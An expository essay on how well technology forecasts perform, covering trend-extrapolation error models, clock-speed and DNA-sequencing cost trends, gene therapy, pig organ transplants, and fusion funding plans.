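A forecaster who extends a trend should be able to give the chance of missing by a given amount. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a way to do this and tested it on old data. In their model, the logarithm of cost, $y$, follows a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

In a random walk model, the log cost changes each year by the drift $\mu$, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. The more traditional approach fits a straight line through the log costs and treats a bad year as a temporary departure from it. In the random walk, a bad year has a permanent effect, because the next year starts from wherever the cost ended up.

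The forecaster averages the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends it $\tau$ years from today's cost. In the simplest case, where shocks in different years are unrelated, the variance of the error in log cost is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks, since each year adds another $K^2$ of variance. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of $m$ changes has a variance of $K^2/m$, and extending the trend multiplies the error by $\tau$. Doubling the length of the record halves the second term but leaves the first unchanged, so the forecast would be uncertain even if the trend were known perfectly. The formula also assumes that $K$ is known. If it is estimated from the same record, the expected squared error relative to the estimated $K$ is about 12% larger with 20 yearly changes and twice as large with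 five.

Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database. They took what was available, from transistors and solar modules to industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 series whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they pretended to be in some past year and used only the previous six years of costs to forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

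The errors grew with the forecasting horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond's explanation is that shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so an unusually good year is often followed by another. They added a parameter $\theta$ for this correlation. If $A$ stands for the bracket in the simpler formula, $\tau + \tau^2/m$, the variance becomes

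$$K^2\left\{A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left[\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)A - 1\right]\right\}$$

This reduces to the simpler formula when $\theta = 0$. With $\theta = 0.63$, the model matched the observed errors well at nearly every forecast horizon from 1 to 20 years.

They chose $\theta = 0.63$ because it fitted the forecast errors. Averaging the estimates from individual series gave about 0.25, but the resulting error distribution did not match the data. They thought the series were too short to estimate $\theta$ reliably. The higher value may also partly compensate for something else, such as a drift that changes over time. Either way, the correction gives more realistic error bars.

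A bigger concern is that Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 series by checking each technology's complete record for improvement, which a forecaster in the past couldn't have done. One of the 13 series they dropped was for American nuclear power, which became more expensive. They report that expert forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. The test therefore supports trend forecasts for technologies that keep improving, but not the assumption that a given technology will do so. There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years, although fewer series were long enough to check.

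### A worked example

Suppose an invented device costs $15,000 today and will sell widely once it costs $100. Over the past $m = 20$ yearly changes, its log cost has drifted down by 0.5 a year, or about 39%, with yearly noise of $K = 0.2$. The cost has to fall 150-fold, and $\ln(150) \approx 5.0$, so the trend reaches $100 in $5.0/0.5 = 10$ years.

The standard error of the forecast at $\tau = 10$ is

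$$0.2 \times \sqrt{10 + \frac{10^2}{20}} = 0.2 \times \sqrt{15} \approx 0.77$$

An error of 0.77 in log cost is a factor of about 2.2, so a price of $46 or $217 in ten years would be a typical error. Because the price is falling so fast, the timing error is only about 1.5 years (0.77 divided by the drift of 0.5). Correcting for correlated shocks with $\theta = 0.63$ raises the standard error to about 1.04, which is a factor of 2.8 in price and 2.1 years in timing. A 95% range is therefore roughly four years either side of the forecast date.

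In this approximation, the timing error is proportional to $K$ divided by the size of the drift. The table applies the same calculation to five technologies, using Farmer and Lafond's estimates of drift and noise. Each row assumes 20 past changes, a ten-year forecast and $\theta = 0.63$.

| Technology | Drift per year | Noise ($K$) | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | 2.5 |
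| Hard disk drives | −0.58 | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.45 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 7.8 |
| Magnesium | −0.04 | 0.09 | About 12 |

Solar module prices were less noisy than those of any of the computer hardware, but they fell so slowly that the same calculation gives a much less precise date. A steep trend isn't enough on its own either, because Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be noisier, with $K$ averaging about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the size of the drift. At a drift of −0.5, a typical technology would have a $K$ of 0.40 and a timing error of just over four years. Transistors were easier to date because their costs fell quickly and, for that speed, unusually steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster still, but so erratically that the timing error would be about twice as large.

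### Where the trends broke

These error bars are based on ordinary fluctuations in cost data, including some changes of trend. They can't be used to predict when a particular trend will reach a physical limit, as happened in computing with clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second.

The roadmaps' forecasts of clock speed were accurate for a while. The 1999 edition gave 2.1 gigahertz (GHz) for 2001, and the trade site Design & Reuse reported that chipmakers were reaching it that year. The 2001 edition, which used a lower starting figure of 1.7 GHz, projected 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. But clock speeds stalled in the 2000s, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), and the report describes even a 4.7 GHz chip as a possible exception. The speed at which a computer could run a single sequence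 of instructions improved by more than 50% a year until about 2004, and much more slowly after that.

The main cause was power. Moore had argued in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster without using more power per unit of area. In practice this depended on lowering the voltage as circuits shrank, and by 2001 engineers could no longer lower it as much (15% per generation, according to Kahng, compared with 30% before). Faster chips therefore needed more power, until any further increase made little economic sense.

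Kahng's presentation identified a second limit. Clock speeds had been doubling with each generation, but only half of that improvement came from smaller transistors. The other half came from doing fewer steps of logic in each cycle, and designers were running out of steps to remove. Moore had used the same kind of analysis in 1975, when he separated a trend into its causes and found that one was nearly exhausted. The roadmap already allowed for slower growth, yet its figure for 2010 was still more than twice the speed of the exceptional 4.7 GHz chip.

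Some readers treated these targets as data. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*, the source note for one of Kurzweil's charts, cites the 2002 roadmap update for every point from 2001 to 2016. Most of that part of the curve was therefore a projection, and a reader who extended it would have been basing one extrapolation on another.

AnandTech's *Looking to the Future*, which describes the last report of the international roadmap, attributes talk of an end to Moore's law partly to economics, because each new generation of smaller transistors offered less improvement relative to its development cost. Computation could still get cheaper despite slower clocks, because chipmakers could put several processors on one chip and run them in parallel. The National Research Council's measure leaves out most of that benefit because it covers only a single sequence of instructions.

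A cost trend can also continue while a related forecast fails. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That forecast is almost certain to fail, because solar supplied about 9% of electricity in 2025, according to Ember, and electricity is only part of energy consumption. They had not tested a method for forecasting production and gave no error range for this figure. The International Energy Agency scenario they contrasted it with, in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050, now looks too low.

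### Why computing power doesn't determine what programs can do

Moore's 1965 article also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and personal portable communications equipment, but he gave dates only for his forecasts of the number of components and their cost. Home computers also depended on software and consumer demand, which his graph didn't measure.

We can predict when a program will become useful from the trend in computing power if the program already exists and speed is the only obstacle. The National Research Council gives the example of tomorrow's weather forecast, which is useless if it takes 24 hours to compute but valuable if it takes 12. If a working forecasting program needs twice the available speed, the trend gives a reasonable estimate of when it will be useful. Even then, the trend has to measure speed that the program can use. Dividing a program's work among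 several processors can require rewriting it, and the Council notes concerns that such programming had not been broadly successful.

The 2001 roadmap extended this idea in a table for handheld devices, which projected a rise from 0.3 billion operations a second in 2001 to about 5,000 billion in 2016. The table matched this rise with applications that progressed from still images to real-time video and then real-time interpretation. Engineers already had a standard method of compressing video and could count the operations it needed, but interpretation also depended on the quality of the translation program, which a faster processor does not improve. Kahng's slides include a half-serious "Law of Observed Functionality", by which the number of transistors grows exponentially while their usefulness grows only linearly.

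To date a new capability from a hardware trend, a forecaster therefore has to estimate how much computation it will need, and that estimate can easily be the largest source of error. Suppose, in the worked example, that nobody knows the required cost per unit of computation to better than a factor of 1,000. At a drift of −0.5 a year, this alone spreads the possible dates over $\ln(1000)/0.5$, or about 14 years, while the trend itself contributes a standard error of about two years. A better algorithm could bring the date forward by reducing the computation needed. If nobody knows how to write the program, there is no known amount to put into the formula, which is a problem for forecasts of general AI based on hardware trends.

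## Where did forecasts for biology and genetic engineering succeed, and where did they fail?

Forecasts about reading DNA have mostly succeeded. Although biology and genetic engineering, like computing, have working products and decades of cost data, forecasts about making a living body do something new have often been wrong by more than ten years. Some, such as Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, still haven't come true.

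### Reading the human genome

The Human Genome Project set out to read the full sequence of human DNA, which has about 3 billion pairs of chemical units called bases. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy (DOE) paid for the American part of the work. Their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), projected spending of about $200 million a year for roughly 15 years, for a total of about $3 billion and a finish in 2005.

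In 1990 nobody could sequence the human genome at that price. Researchers had read just over 5 million bases of human DNA, less than 0.2% of the total. Each finished base, meaning one whose accuracy had been adequately confirmed, cost $2 to $5, so the whole genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. One person with one of the best machines could finish about 2,000 bases a day and would have needed about 4,000 years to finish the genome.

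The planners therefore decided not to start on anything as large as a whole chromosome until the cost fell to 50 cents a base, and to review the cost after five years. They thought it "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would be enough, so they also funded research into new ones.

The existing method of sequencing DNA turned out to be good enough. The project kept using Sanger sequencing but greatly improved it, according to *Human Genome Project* from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). By November 2002, sequencing a finished base cost less than 9 cents, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals*. The international consortium announced an essentially complete sequence in April 2003, two years early.

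Whether the project finished early depends on what counts as finishing. The 1990 plan's goals included "determination of the complete sequence of human DNA". Oak Ridge lists a later, narrower goal of sequencing 95% of the gene-containing part at 99.99% accuracy. The 2003 sequence beat that goal by covering 99% of that part, but it covered only 92% of the whole genome and had almost 400 gaps. Another consortium filled the gaps in March 2022, 17 years after the original target.

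The budget forecast was also close, though it's hard to say how close. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the cost to NIH at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The yearly figures in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project Funding* total about $3.7 billion for both agencies from 1990 to 2003, apparently without adjustment for inflation. Spending was well below $200 million in 1991 and more than twice that by 2003. Only a small fraction went to sequencing human DNA, and the rest paid for work such as studying other organisms and developing new laboratory methods.

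The planners were much less accurate about what the sequence would contain. They estimated that humans had 50,000 to 100,000 genes, while the current count of protein-coding genes is about 20,000. This error didn't affect the schedule, because a sequencing machine reads a base the same way whether or not it belongs to a gene. The planners gave no date for treating genetic diseases, which would require knowing what the genes do. They wrote only that the project would help doctors "eventually treat" many of these diseases.

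### A cost trend that broke twice

NHGRI has also tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. The cost fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. The July 2026 version of Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) still ends in 2022.

The cost of sequencing a genome fell unevenly. In January 2008 the centres switched from Sanger sequencing to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel, and NHGRI dates the sudden break in the trend to that month. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* (2026) lists the cost as about $3 million in January 2008 and $750,000 later that year.

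From 2001 to January 2008, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 42% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have predicted a cost of about $440,000 in July 2011. *Sequencing the Connectome*, a 2012 proposal to map brain connections by sequencing DNA, used a price of $0.10 per million bases. NHGRI assumes that the newer machines must read a 3-billion-base genome 30 times to get a reliable result. That is 90 billion bases, which would cost $9,000 at that price, so the forecast would have been about 50 times too high.

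Extending the new trend would have been just as misleading. *Sequencing the Connectome* put the improvement from January 2008 to July 2011 at 1,000-fold, or 15-fold a year, but it counted those three and a half years as two and a half. The actual rate was closer to sevenfold a year. The paper acknowledged that such a pace couldn't last indefinitely, but suggested that another 100-fold fall in cost "over the next few years" would not be surprising. On NHGRI's assumptions, the 2022 cost of $525 per genome works out at about 0.6 cents per million bases, a 17-fold fall in 11 years.

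*The real cost of sequencing* explains why long exponential trends can behave like this. Each technology tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it reaches its limits. A smooth trend over several decades is the sum of many such curves. In sequencing, one new technology produced such a large jump that the change from one curve to the next was easy to see.

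People who knew which technologies were in development did better than the trend. In 2004, NIH's *RFA-HG-04-002*, a call for grant applications, put the cost of a mammalian-sized genome at $10 million to $50 million and aimed to cut it at least 100-fold, with a proof of principle or early commercial product possible within five years. A parallel call aimed for a 10,000-fold cut in about ten years. When NHGRI announced the first grants that October, it stated the goals as a $100,000 genome within five years and, in the longer term, a $1,000 genome. In the institute's cost series, the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on time, but was still several thousand dollars in 2014. These were partly goals that NIH was paying people to meet, so they are not a pure test of foresight.

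The cost series also excludes most data analysis, and since 2008 its estimates have applied only to species that already have a reference genome for researchers to compare their fragments with. Sequencing a species for the first time costs more. The $95 million and $525 figures are therefore not for exactly the same product.

Writing DNA, or chemically assembling a chosen sequence, is similar in that customers can order a sequence by the letter and check it by reading it back. Oak Ridge dates high-throughput synthesis of short DNA strands to 1994. Checking the sequence, however, doesn't show what the DNA will do inside a person.

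### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by changing the genes in a patient's cells. The first approved trial of such a treatment began in September 1990, when W. French Anderson's team at NIH treated a four-year-old girl who lacked a working gene for adenosine deaminase, an enzyme the immune system needs. They took some of her white blood cells, used a virus to insert a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells to her body.

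Some experts had been cautious. Before the trial, Buderi reported in *Controversy Surrounds Gene Therapy Effort* that many researchers thought it was too early to put genes into people. Before any gene therapy had succeeded, MIT Technology Review reported a warning from a researcher named Williamson that it might work only for some of the diseases caused by a single defective gene.

Forecasts became bolder once the trial was under way. *How do you define a human being?* (Highfield, 1991), a *Daily Telegraph* profile of Anderson, said that gene therapy promised to change the face of medicine "in the Nineties". Just over five years after the first treatment, more than 100 trials with nearly 600 patients were under way, according to *Pioneer James Wilson Reflects On Gene Therapy's Hopes, Hype* (Kreeger).

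In December 1995 a panel that NIH's director had commissioned called for more basic research and warned against overselling gene therapy. In Brown's *Industry, Researchers Decry Tone of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*, Alan Smith of the biotechnology company Genzyme agreed that hype was unhelpful but pointed out that companies also have to raise money. That need gave companies a reason to predict early dates whatever their scientists believed. BioWorld reported that in 1997 Anderson himself told an industry audience that gene therapy that would "really revolutionize medicine" was decades away.

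In September 1999, doctors in a University of Pennsylvania trial infused a modified cold virus carrying a working gene into the liver of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs. He died four days later after a massive immune reaction. None of the 17 people treated before him had reacted this way.

Soon afterwards *Gene therapy*, a review in the *BMJ*, covered ten years of trials with more than 3,000 patients. It concluded that early speculation that gene therapy would quickly revolutionise medicine had "clearly been wrong". The main problems were getting genes into the right cells, controlling them once they were there, and the immune response.

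French doctors had meanwhile achieved the first convincing success, in children with an inherited immune deficiency called X-SCID. But in September 2002 one of the boys developed a leukaemia-like cancer, and a second boy did three months later. *Grim tally from gene therapy* (2005), a press article reposted by the campaign group GMWatch, reports that one boy died in October 2004, and that US regulators suspended three similar trials after doctors diagnosed a third case. The virus used to carry the therapeutic gene had inserted it near a gene that can cause cancer, and had switched that gene on.

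China approved a gene therapy for head and neck cancer in 2003. The European Union approved its first, Glybera, in 2012, but so few patients received it that the company let the licence lapse five years later. In 2016, Europe approved a treatment for Anderson's original target, adenosine deaminase deficiency, 26 years after his trial. The United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, a form of blindness, in 2017. The forecast of "in the Nineties", taken literally, was therefore at least 12 years too early for Europe and 17 for inherited disease in the United States, even if a single approval counts as changing medicine.

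### Insulin arrived quickly

Some medical uses of genetic engineering arrived quickly. In 1978 scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech and the City of Hope hospital in California used bacteria to make human insulin, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it four years later.

Making insulin in engineered bacteria needed much less new biology than gene therapy. The bacteria stayed in a factory tank, and chemists could check the protein before anyone injected it. Doctors had been treating diabetes with insulin from pigs and cattle since the 1920s, so they already knew what it did, roughly how much to give and how to tell whether it was working.

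The benefit was also modest at first. Seventeen years later, Times Higher Education's *We'll never get into these genes* complained that human insulin seemed little better than the animal product and cost much more. It also described human insulin as still the technique's main product. That was unfair, because companies were by then using engineered cells to make other important drugs, such as growth hormone. But a forecast of cheaper or much better diabetes treatment would have been less accurate than a forecast that bacteria would make human insulin.

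### Pig organs for people

Surgeons have been trying to transplant animal organs into people for decades. In 1984 surgeons gave an infant known as Baby Fae a baboon's heart, but she died after 21 days (Sawyer 1996, *U is on cutting edge of transplant technology*). In the 1990s companies began adding human genes to pigs so that the recipient's immune system would be less likely to attack the organs.

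Frontline's *the business of xenotransplantation* recorded two forecasts. Around mid-1994, the British company Imutran, which had bred the first such pig, said its animals might be eligible for human trials by 1996. In early 1996, an analyst at the investment firm Salomon Brothers forecast a $6 billion market by 2010.

By September 1996 Imutran had 25 volunteers for pig organ transplants but needed approval from seven government bodies, according to Animal People's *Attack of the gene splicers wins hearts and minds* (1996). The transplants never took place. By early 2001 Imutran's owner, Novartis, had merged it into a new company. A rival, PPL Therapeutics, had by then lost its main backer for pig organs and found new money only for stem cell research.

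The forecast of human trials by 1996 came true in a narrower sense. In July 1995 the FDA let Duke University test pig livers with three human genes on a small number of patients with liver failure. Frontline describes how doctors passed one patient's blood through a pig liver outside his body while he waited for a human liver. An organ used this way has to work for only hours, which is much less demanding than lasting for years inside a patient.

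The first living recipient of a genetically edited pig kidney received it in Boston in 2024. He died 52 days later of heart problems that researchers considered unrelated to the transplant, according to HealthDay's *Pig Kidney Kept Man Alive For A Year* (2026). Towana Looney received a pig kidney in New York that November and kept it for 130 days. Tim Andrews received his in Boston in January 2025 and went 271 days without dialysis. In November 2026, eGenesis, which bred the pig, and Mass General Brigham, which did the operation, announced that another patient, Molly Falco, had become the first to go a full year. By then six people had received eGenesis kidneys, all under an FDA scheme that allows patients to try unapproved treatments.

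No regulator has yet approved a pig organ for general use, 16 years after the year for which the analyst forecast $6 billion in annual sales, or at least a market of that size. eGenesis expects to start a 33-patient trial in the first quarter of 2027, and International Business Times' *Genetically Engineered Pig Kidneys Show Success In Human Transplant Trials* reports that the company aims for marketing approval by the end of 2029.

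### Why living bodies are harder to forecast

Unlike a DNA sample in a sequencing machine, a body reacts to treatment, and doctors' response to that reaction can cause further changes. According to the Daily Tribune's *Pig Kidney Bridge to Human Transplant Marks Medical First* (2026), Andrews's immune system attacked his pig kidney early on, and doctors treated the rejection. After about six months he had an infection, so they reduced the drugs suppressing his immune system. The kidney then developed inflammation and damage to its small blood vessels, and eventually failed. To predict how long it would last, a forecaster would have had to anticipate the infection, the doctors' decision and the kidney's reaction.

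Some harms also appear only in a few people. Gelsinger's reaction came after 17 others had tolerated the treatment, and the first French leukaemia appeared years after the trial had seemed to succeed. New harms are still emerging. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Precision medicine’s rosy predictions haven’t come true* links to an October 2026 *Atlantic* article by Roxanne Khamsi about several distressing recent cases. Each unexpected harm can add years of research, and forecasters can't know how many such harms there will be.

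Learning from patients is also slow. eGenesis's first five transplants took place over about two and a half years, and each result took months to emerge, whereas a sequencing centre can test a change to its method in days. In the EXTEND trial of a different pig kidney, United Therapeutics will judge the results 24 weeks after each operation, though Andrews's kidney failed later than that. The company will also follow the recipients for the rest of their lives.

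Regulation also causes delays, but they are hard to separate from delays caused by the biology. Imutran needed seven approvals, which was a real obstacle. US regulators suspended trials in 2005, but they did so because children had developed cancer. The FDA had been willing to allow altered pig livers as early as 1995, and it approved human insulin within four years of the laboratory work. For EXTEND, United Therapeutics is combining the usual three phases into one trial, which should save time if the kidney works.

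### CRISPR

The forecasts of the 1990s did not include CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. In 2012 researchers showed that they could direct its cutting enzyme, Cas9, to a chosen place in DNA by changing a short strand of guide RNA. Most earlier gene therapy added a working gene without controlling exactly where it went, whereas CRISPR made it much easier to change an existing gene.

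Only 11 years later, in November 2023, the United Kingdom became the first country to approve a CRISPR treatment, Casgevy, for two inherited blood disorders, sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia. Doctors remove some of the patient's blood-forming stem cells and use CRISPR to disable a switch that normally turns off fetal haemoglobin, the form of the oxygen-carrying protein that people make before birth. After chemotherapy clears space in the bone marrow, doctors return the edited cells, which produce fetal haemoglobin in place of the faulty adult form.

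It's less clear how much CRISPR sped up the arrival of a treatment. In December 2023, the United States approved Casgevy, which uses CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, on the same day as Lyfgenia, which treats it by using a virus to add a gene. Without CRISPR, American patients would still have had a gene therapy for the disease at about the same time. Both treatments drew on decades of experience with stem cell transplants.

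CRISPR probably made more difference to pig organs. The eGenesis kidney lacks three sugars that provoke immediate rejection, carries seven human genes, and has inactivated copies of the viruses built into pig DNA. Older methods typically changed one gene at a time, so disabling all of the dozens of viral copies would have been impractical. But United Therapeutics is testing a kidney from pigs with a single inactivated gene, a change researchers had already made in the early 2000s. If this simpler kidney lasts as long as the eGenesis one, CRISPR will have had less effect on when pig organs arrive than it now appears.

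### Repeated tasks and first successes

The sequencing forecasts were better mainly because researchers were repeating one task billions of times. Planners could count the bases they had read, compare the cost with their target, and change course if it wasn't falling fast enough. A forecast could still be badly wrong, as the sudden drop in cost in 2008 and the slowdown after 2011 showed, but anyone tracking the cost would have noticed within a year or two.

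Gene therapy researchers also had numbers, but these mostly measured effort rather than how close anyone was to a safe and effective treatment. *What next for human gene therapy?* (Juengst, 2003) reports that the total number of trials rose from just over 100 in the mid-1990s to almost 1,000 by mid-2003. A graph of trials per year would have looked like rapid progress, but no regulator had yet approved a gene therapy.

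Insulin shows that a first success can also come quickly if the task is narrow and people already understand the system involved. The record for living with a transplanted pig kidney has risen from 52 days to 130, then to 271 and then to a full year. This is a relevant measure of progress, but it describes the best patient so far, not the typical one, and four data points are too few to support a trend.

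Genetic engineering has been in commercial use since 1982, but no one has yet developed a pig kidney that can reliably replace a human one. The record of insulin or DNA sequencing is therefore poor evidence about whether eGenesis will meet its target of getting such a kidney approved by the end of 2029. Earlier attempts to put new genes or organs into people are a closer comparison, and they usually took much longer than their developers expected. The target has a clear criterion and a deadline, but the company has not given a probability of meeting it.

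## Why is an unfinished technology harder to date?

The planners of the Human Genome Project knew how many bases they had to read, how many they had already read and roughly what each one cost. Nobody has comparable figures for a cell-repair machine. Its designers can't list the inventions they still need, and some of those inventions may be impossible. Forecasters can also wait decades to find out whether they were right. Meanwhile budgets and definitions change, and forecasters may have reasons to prefer one date to another.

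### Steps nobody has counted

A machine that needs several advances is less likely to be ready by a given year than any one of them. Suppose it needs ten, and researchers have a 90% chance of completing each one by 2040. If the ten are independent, the chance of completing all of them is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If a machine depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of being finished by a given date, the chance of finishing all ten by then is about 35%. Ten specialists could each be rightly confident about their own step, even though the whole machine will probably miss the date. In practice, steps are rarely independent, because a budget cut or a shared mistake can delay several at once. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of finishing all ten is between 35% and 90%.

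Fusion power, which would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei as the sun does, needs even more steps. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) lists 21 "Major Program Elements" for a demonstration power station, such as controlling impurities, handling radioactive fuel and maintaining the plant. If each element independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing all 21 would be 11%. For an even chance overall, each would need a chance of about 97%. The plan describes these as the elements "identifiable at this time", so there could have been others the planners hadn't thought of.

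When each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up. Suppose a technology needs five successive stages that take five years each on average, and the length of each stage follows an exponential distribution. This means the chance of finishing a stage in the coming year is always the same, however long researchers have already spent on it. If the stages are independent, the total time has

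$$\text{mean} = 5 \times 5 = 25 \text{ years}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = 5\sqrt{5} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

An 80% range for the arrival time is about 12 to 40 years. If the forecaster has overlooked two more stages of the same kind, the mean arrival time rises to 35 years, and the chance of arrival within 25 years drops from 56% to 24%. The forecaster can't detect the mistake from the early stages, because they take just as long either way.

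Forecasters can also count too many steps. A new method may make some of them unnecessary, and a technology may have several rival approaches, only one of which has to work. If three independent approaches each have a 35% chance of working by 2040, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them will. ERDA's planners favoured the tokamak, which holds hot fuel in a ring-shaped magnetic field, but they intended to keep testing several alternatives.

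### Insight and accumulated effort

Some steps need only time and money, while others need an idea that nobody has had yet. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call the first kind "grind" and the second "insight", and argue that people are quite good at predicting grind. Project managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved. Release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom absurd. Moore's law is the extreme case, where the work of many engineers averages out to fairly steady growth.

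Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If general AI also needs new insights, its arrival may be even harder to date than the proof, because mathematicians at least know what they are trying to prove.

The exponential distribution is a reasonable model of waiting for an insight, since another year without one may reveal little about how close it is. Ordinary engineering takes a more predictable amount of time. If each of the five stages took five years, give or take one, the total would still average 25 years, but its standard deviation would be only about 2.2 years, a fifth of what the exponential model gives.

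In his foreword to *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition of Drexler's 1986 book, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued that anyone who could see in detail what will become feasible could probably achieve it much sooner. By this reasoning, someone who knew enough about a missing idea to predict when it will arrive would be close to having it, so better forecasting methods might not help much in predicting insights.

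Forecasters often can't tell in advance whether a technology needs an insight. The genome planners weren't sure that improving the existing sequencing method would be enough, but it was. Fusion researchers struggled through most of the 1960s until Soviet scientists announced that the tokamak held hot fuel much better than other designs. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes enormous improvement over the next two decades, as researchers built larger and more powerful tokamaks. A forecaster in 1975 could extrapolate from the tokamak breakthrough, which a forecaster in 1965 would have had to predict.

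Armstrong and Sotala accept a forecast based on effort only if the forecaster first shows that effort is enough. They found that this step was often missing from arguments that general AI will arrive when computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Their distinction between problems that effort alone can solve and problems that need something more is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing the errors of past forecasts for each kind.

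### Forecasts without feedback

People can become good at a difficult judgement if they make it often and soon learn whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala summarised research on when experts perform well, including work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Their list, slightly reworded, is:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they are judging stays the same | It keeps changing |
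| The decision is about things | The decision is about behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree about it |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
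| They can break the problem into parts | They can't break it into parts |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

In their view, forecasting when human-level AI will arrive clearly met only one of the favourable conditions, that people expect some errors. The lack of feedback was especially serious. A forecaster who makes 25-year forecasts throughout a 40-year career will see results only for those made in the first 15 years, and too late to improve most of the others.

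Expert disagreement is also a reason to be cautious about these forecasts. If large groups of experts with similar training and experience reach opposite conclusions about a date, those conclusions probably don't come from their expertise.

Forecasters can improve the conditions they work under to some extent. Armstrong and Sotala suggest breaking the problem into parts, practising on related questions whose answers come quickly, and making interim predictions. Experts can also write down their criteria as a simple model, which often does better than the same experts' judgement. But someone who predicts next year's laboratory results well may still predict poorly 30 years ahead, particularly if the final steps need an insight.

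### Technologies that may never arrive

If a technology might be impossible, its chance of arriving by year $t$ is

$$P(\text{arrives by } t) = P(\text{possible}) \times P(\text{arrives by } t \mid \text{possible})$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the five-stage technology is possible at all. The chance that it arrives within 25 years is then $0.6 \times 0.56$, or about 34%. The date by which it has a 50% chance of having arrived moves from 23 years away to 35. If the chance that it is possible were below 50%, there would be no such date.

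A long wait is evidence that the technology may be impossible. If it is possible, there is only a 10% chance that it will take more than 40 years, so 40 years without success should lower the chance that it is possible from 60% to about 13%. This calculation assumes that people worked on the stages throughout and that the forecaster counted them correctly. Otherwise, the delay might only mean that researchers ran out of money or that there were more stages than anyone knew.

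ERDA's planners intended to assess the tokamak in 1979. In their main scenario, good results would lead to a demonstration reactor in 1995, and disappointing results would delay it until 2005. If the results were poor enough, the planners would reassess in 1982, and they listed no date for the reactor in that case.

### How money changed the date of fusion power

The date of an unfinished technology also depends on how hard people try to build it. ERDA's planners made this explicit by giving different dates for five levels of funding, which they called "Logics":

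| Level of effort | First demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | Possibly never | Not given |
| II. Moderate expansion | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

The planners warned that at the lowest funding level a practical fusion power system "might never be built", although elsewhere in the plan they described that level's demonstration reactor as only "far out in time". The three middle levels would have cost about the same in total, so choosing between them mainly meant deciding how much to spend each year. The planners also noted that the government could aim for the same dates with less money if it accepted more risk, by moving to each new machine with less evidence from the one before.

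The government chose a slower pace for fusion than the aggressive plan, according to Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), a Congressional Research Service history. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set 2000 as the target for a demonstration reactor, but it didn't provide the money. For 1986, the plan had called for $794 million at the aggressive level and $506 million at the moderate one, in 1978 dollars. The actual 1986 budget was $361.5 million, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Adjusting for inflation would make the shortfall larger.

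Something similar happened to a second plan. FPAC (1990), a report by an advisory committee to the Department of Energy, proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040. Dean writes that this required the yearly budget to rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress instead cut it to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997. Congress then ordered the closure of the main American tokamak and withdrawal from ITER, an international project to build a much larger one.

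ERDA's dates were conditional, and the government never met the conditions for the early ones, so nobody can say whether $15.5 billion would have produced a working reactor by 1998. Dean thought that by 2004 a tokamak cancelled in the early 1990s would probably have achieved ignition, the point at which fusion keeps its own fuel hot. But nobody can check his claim, and he had chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan and later ran an organisation that promotes fusion.

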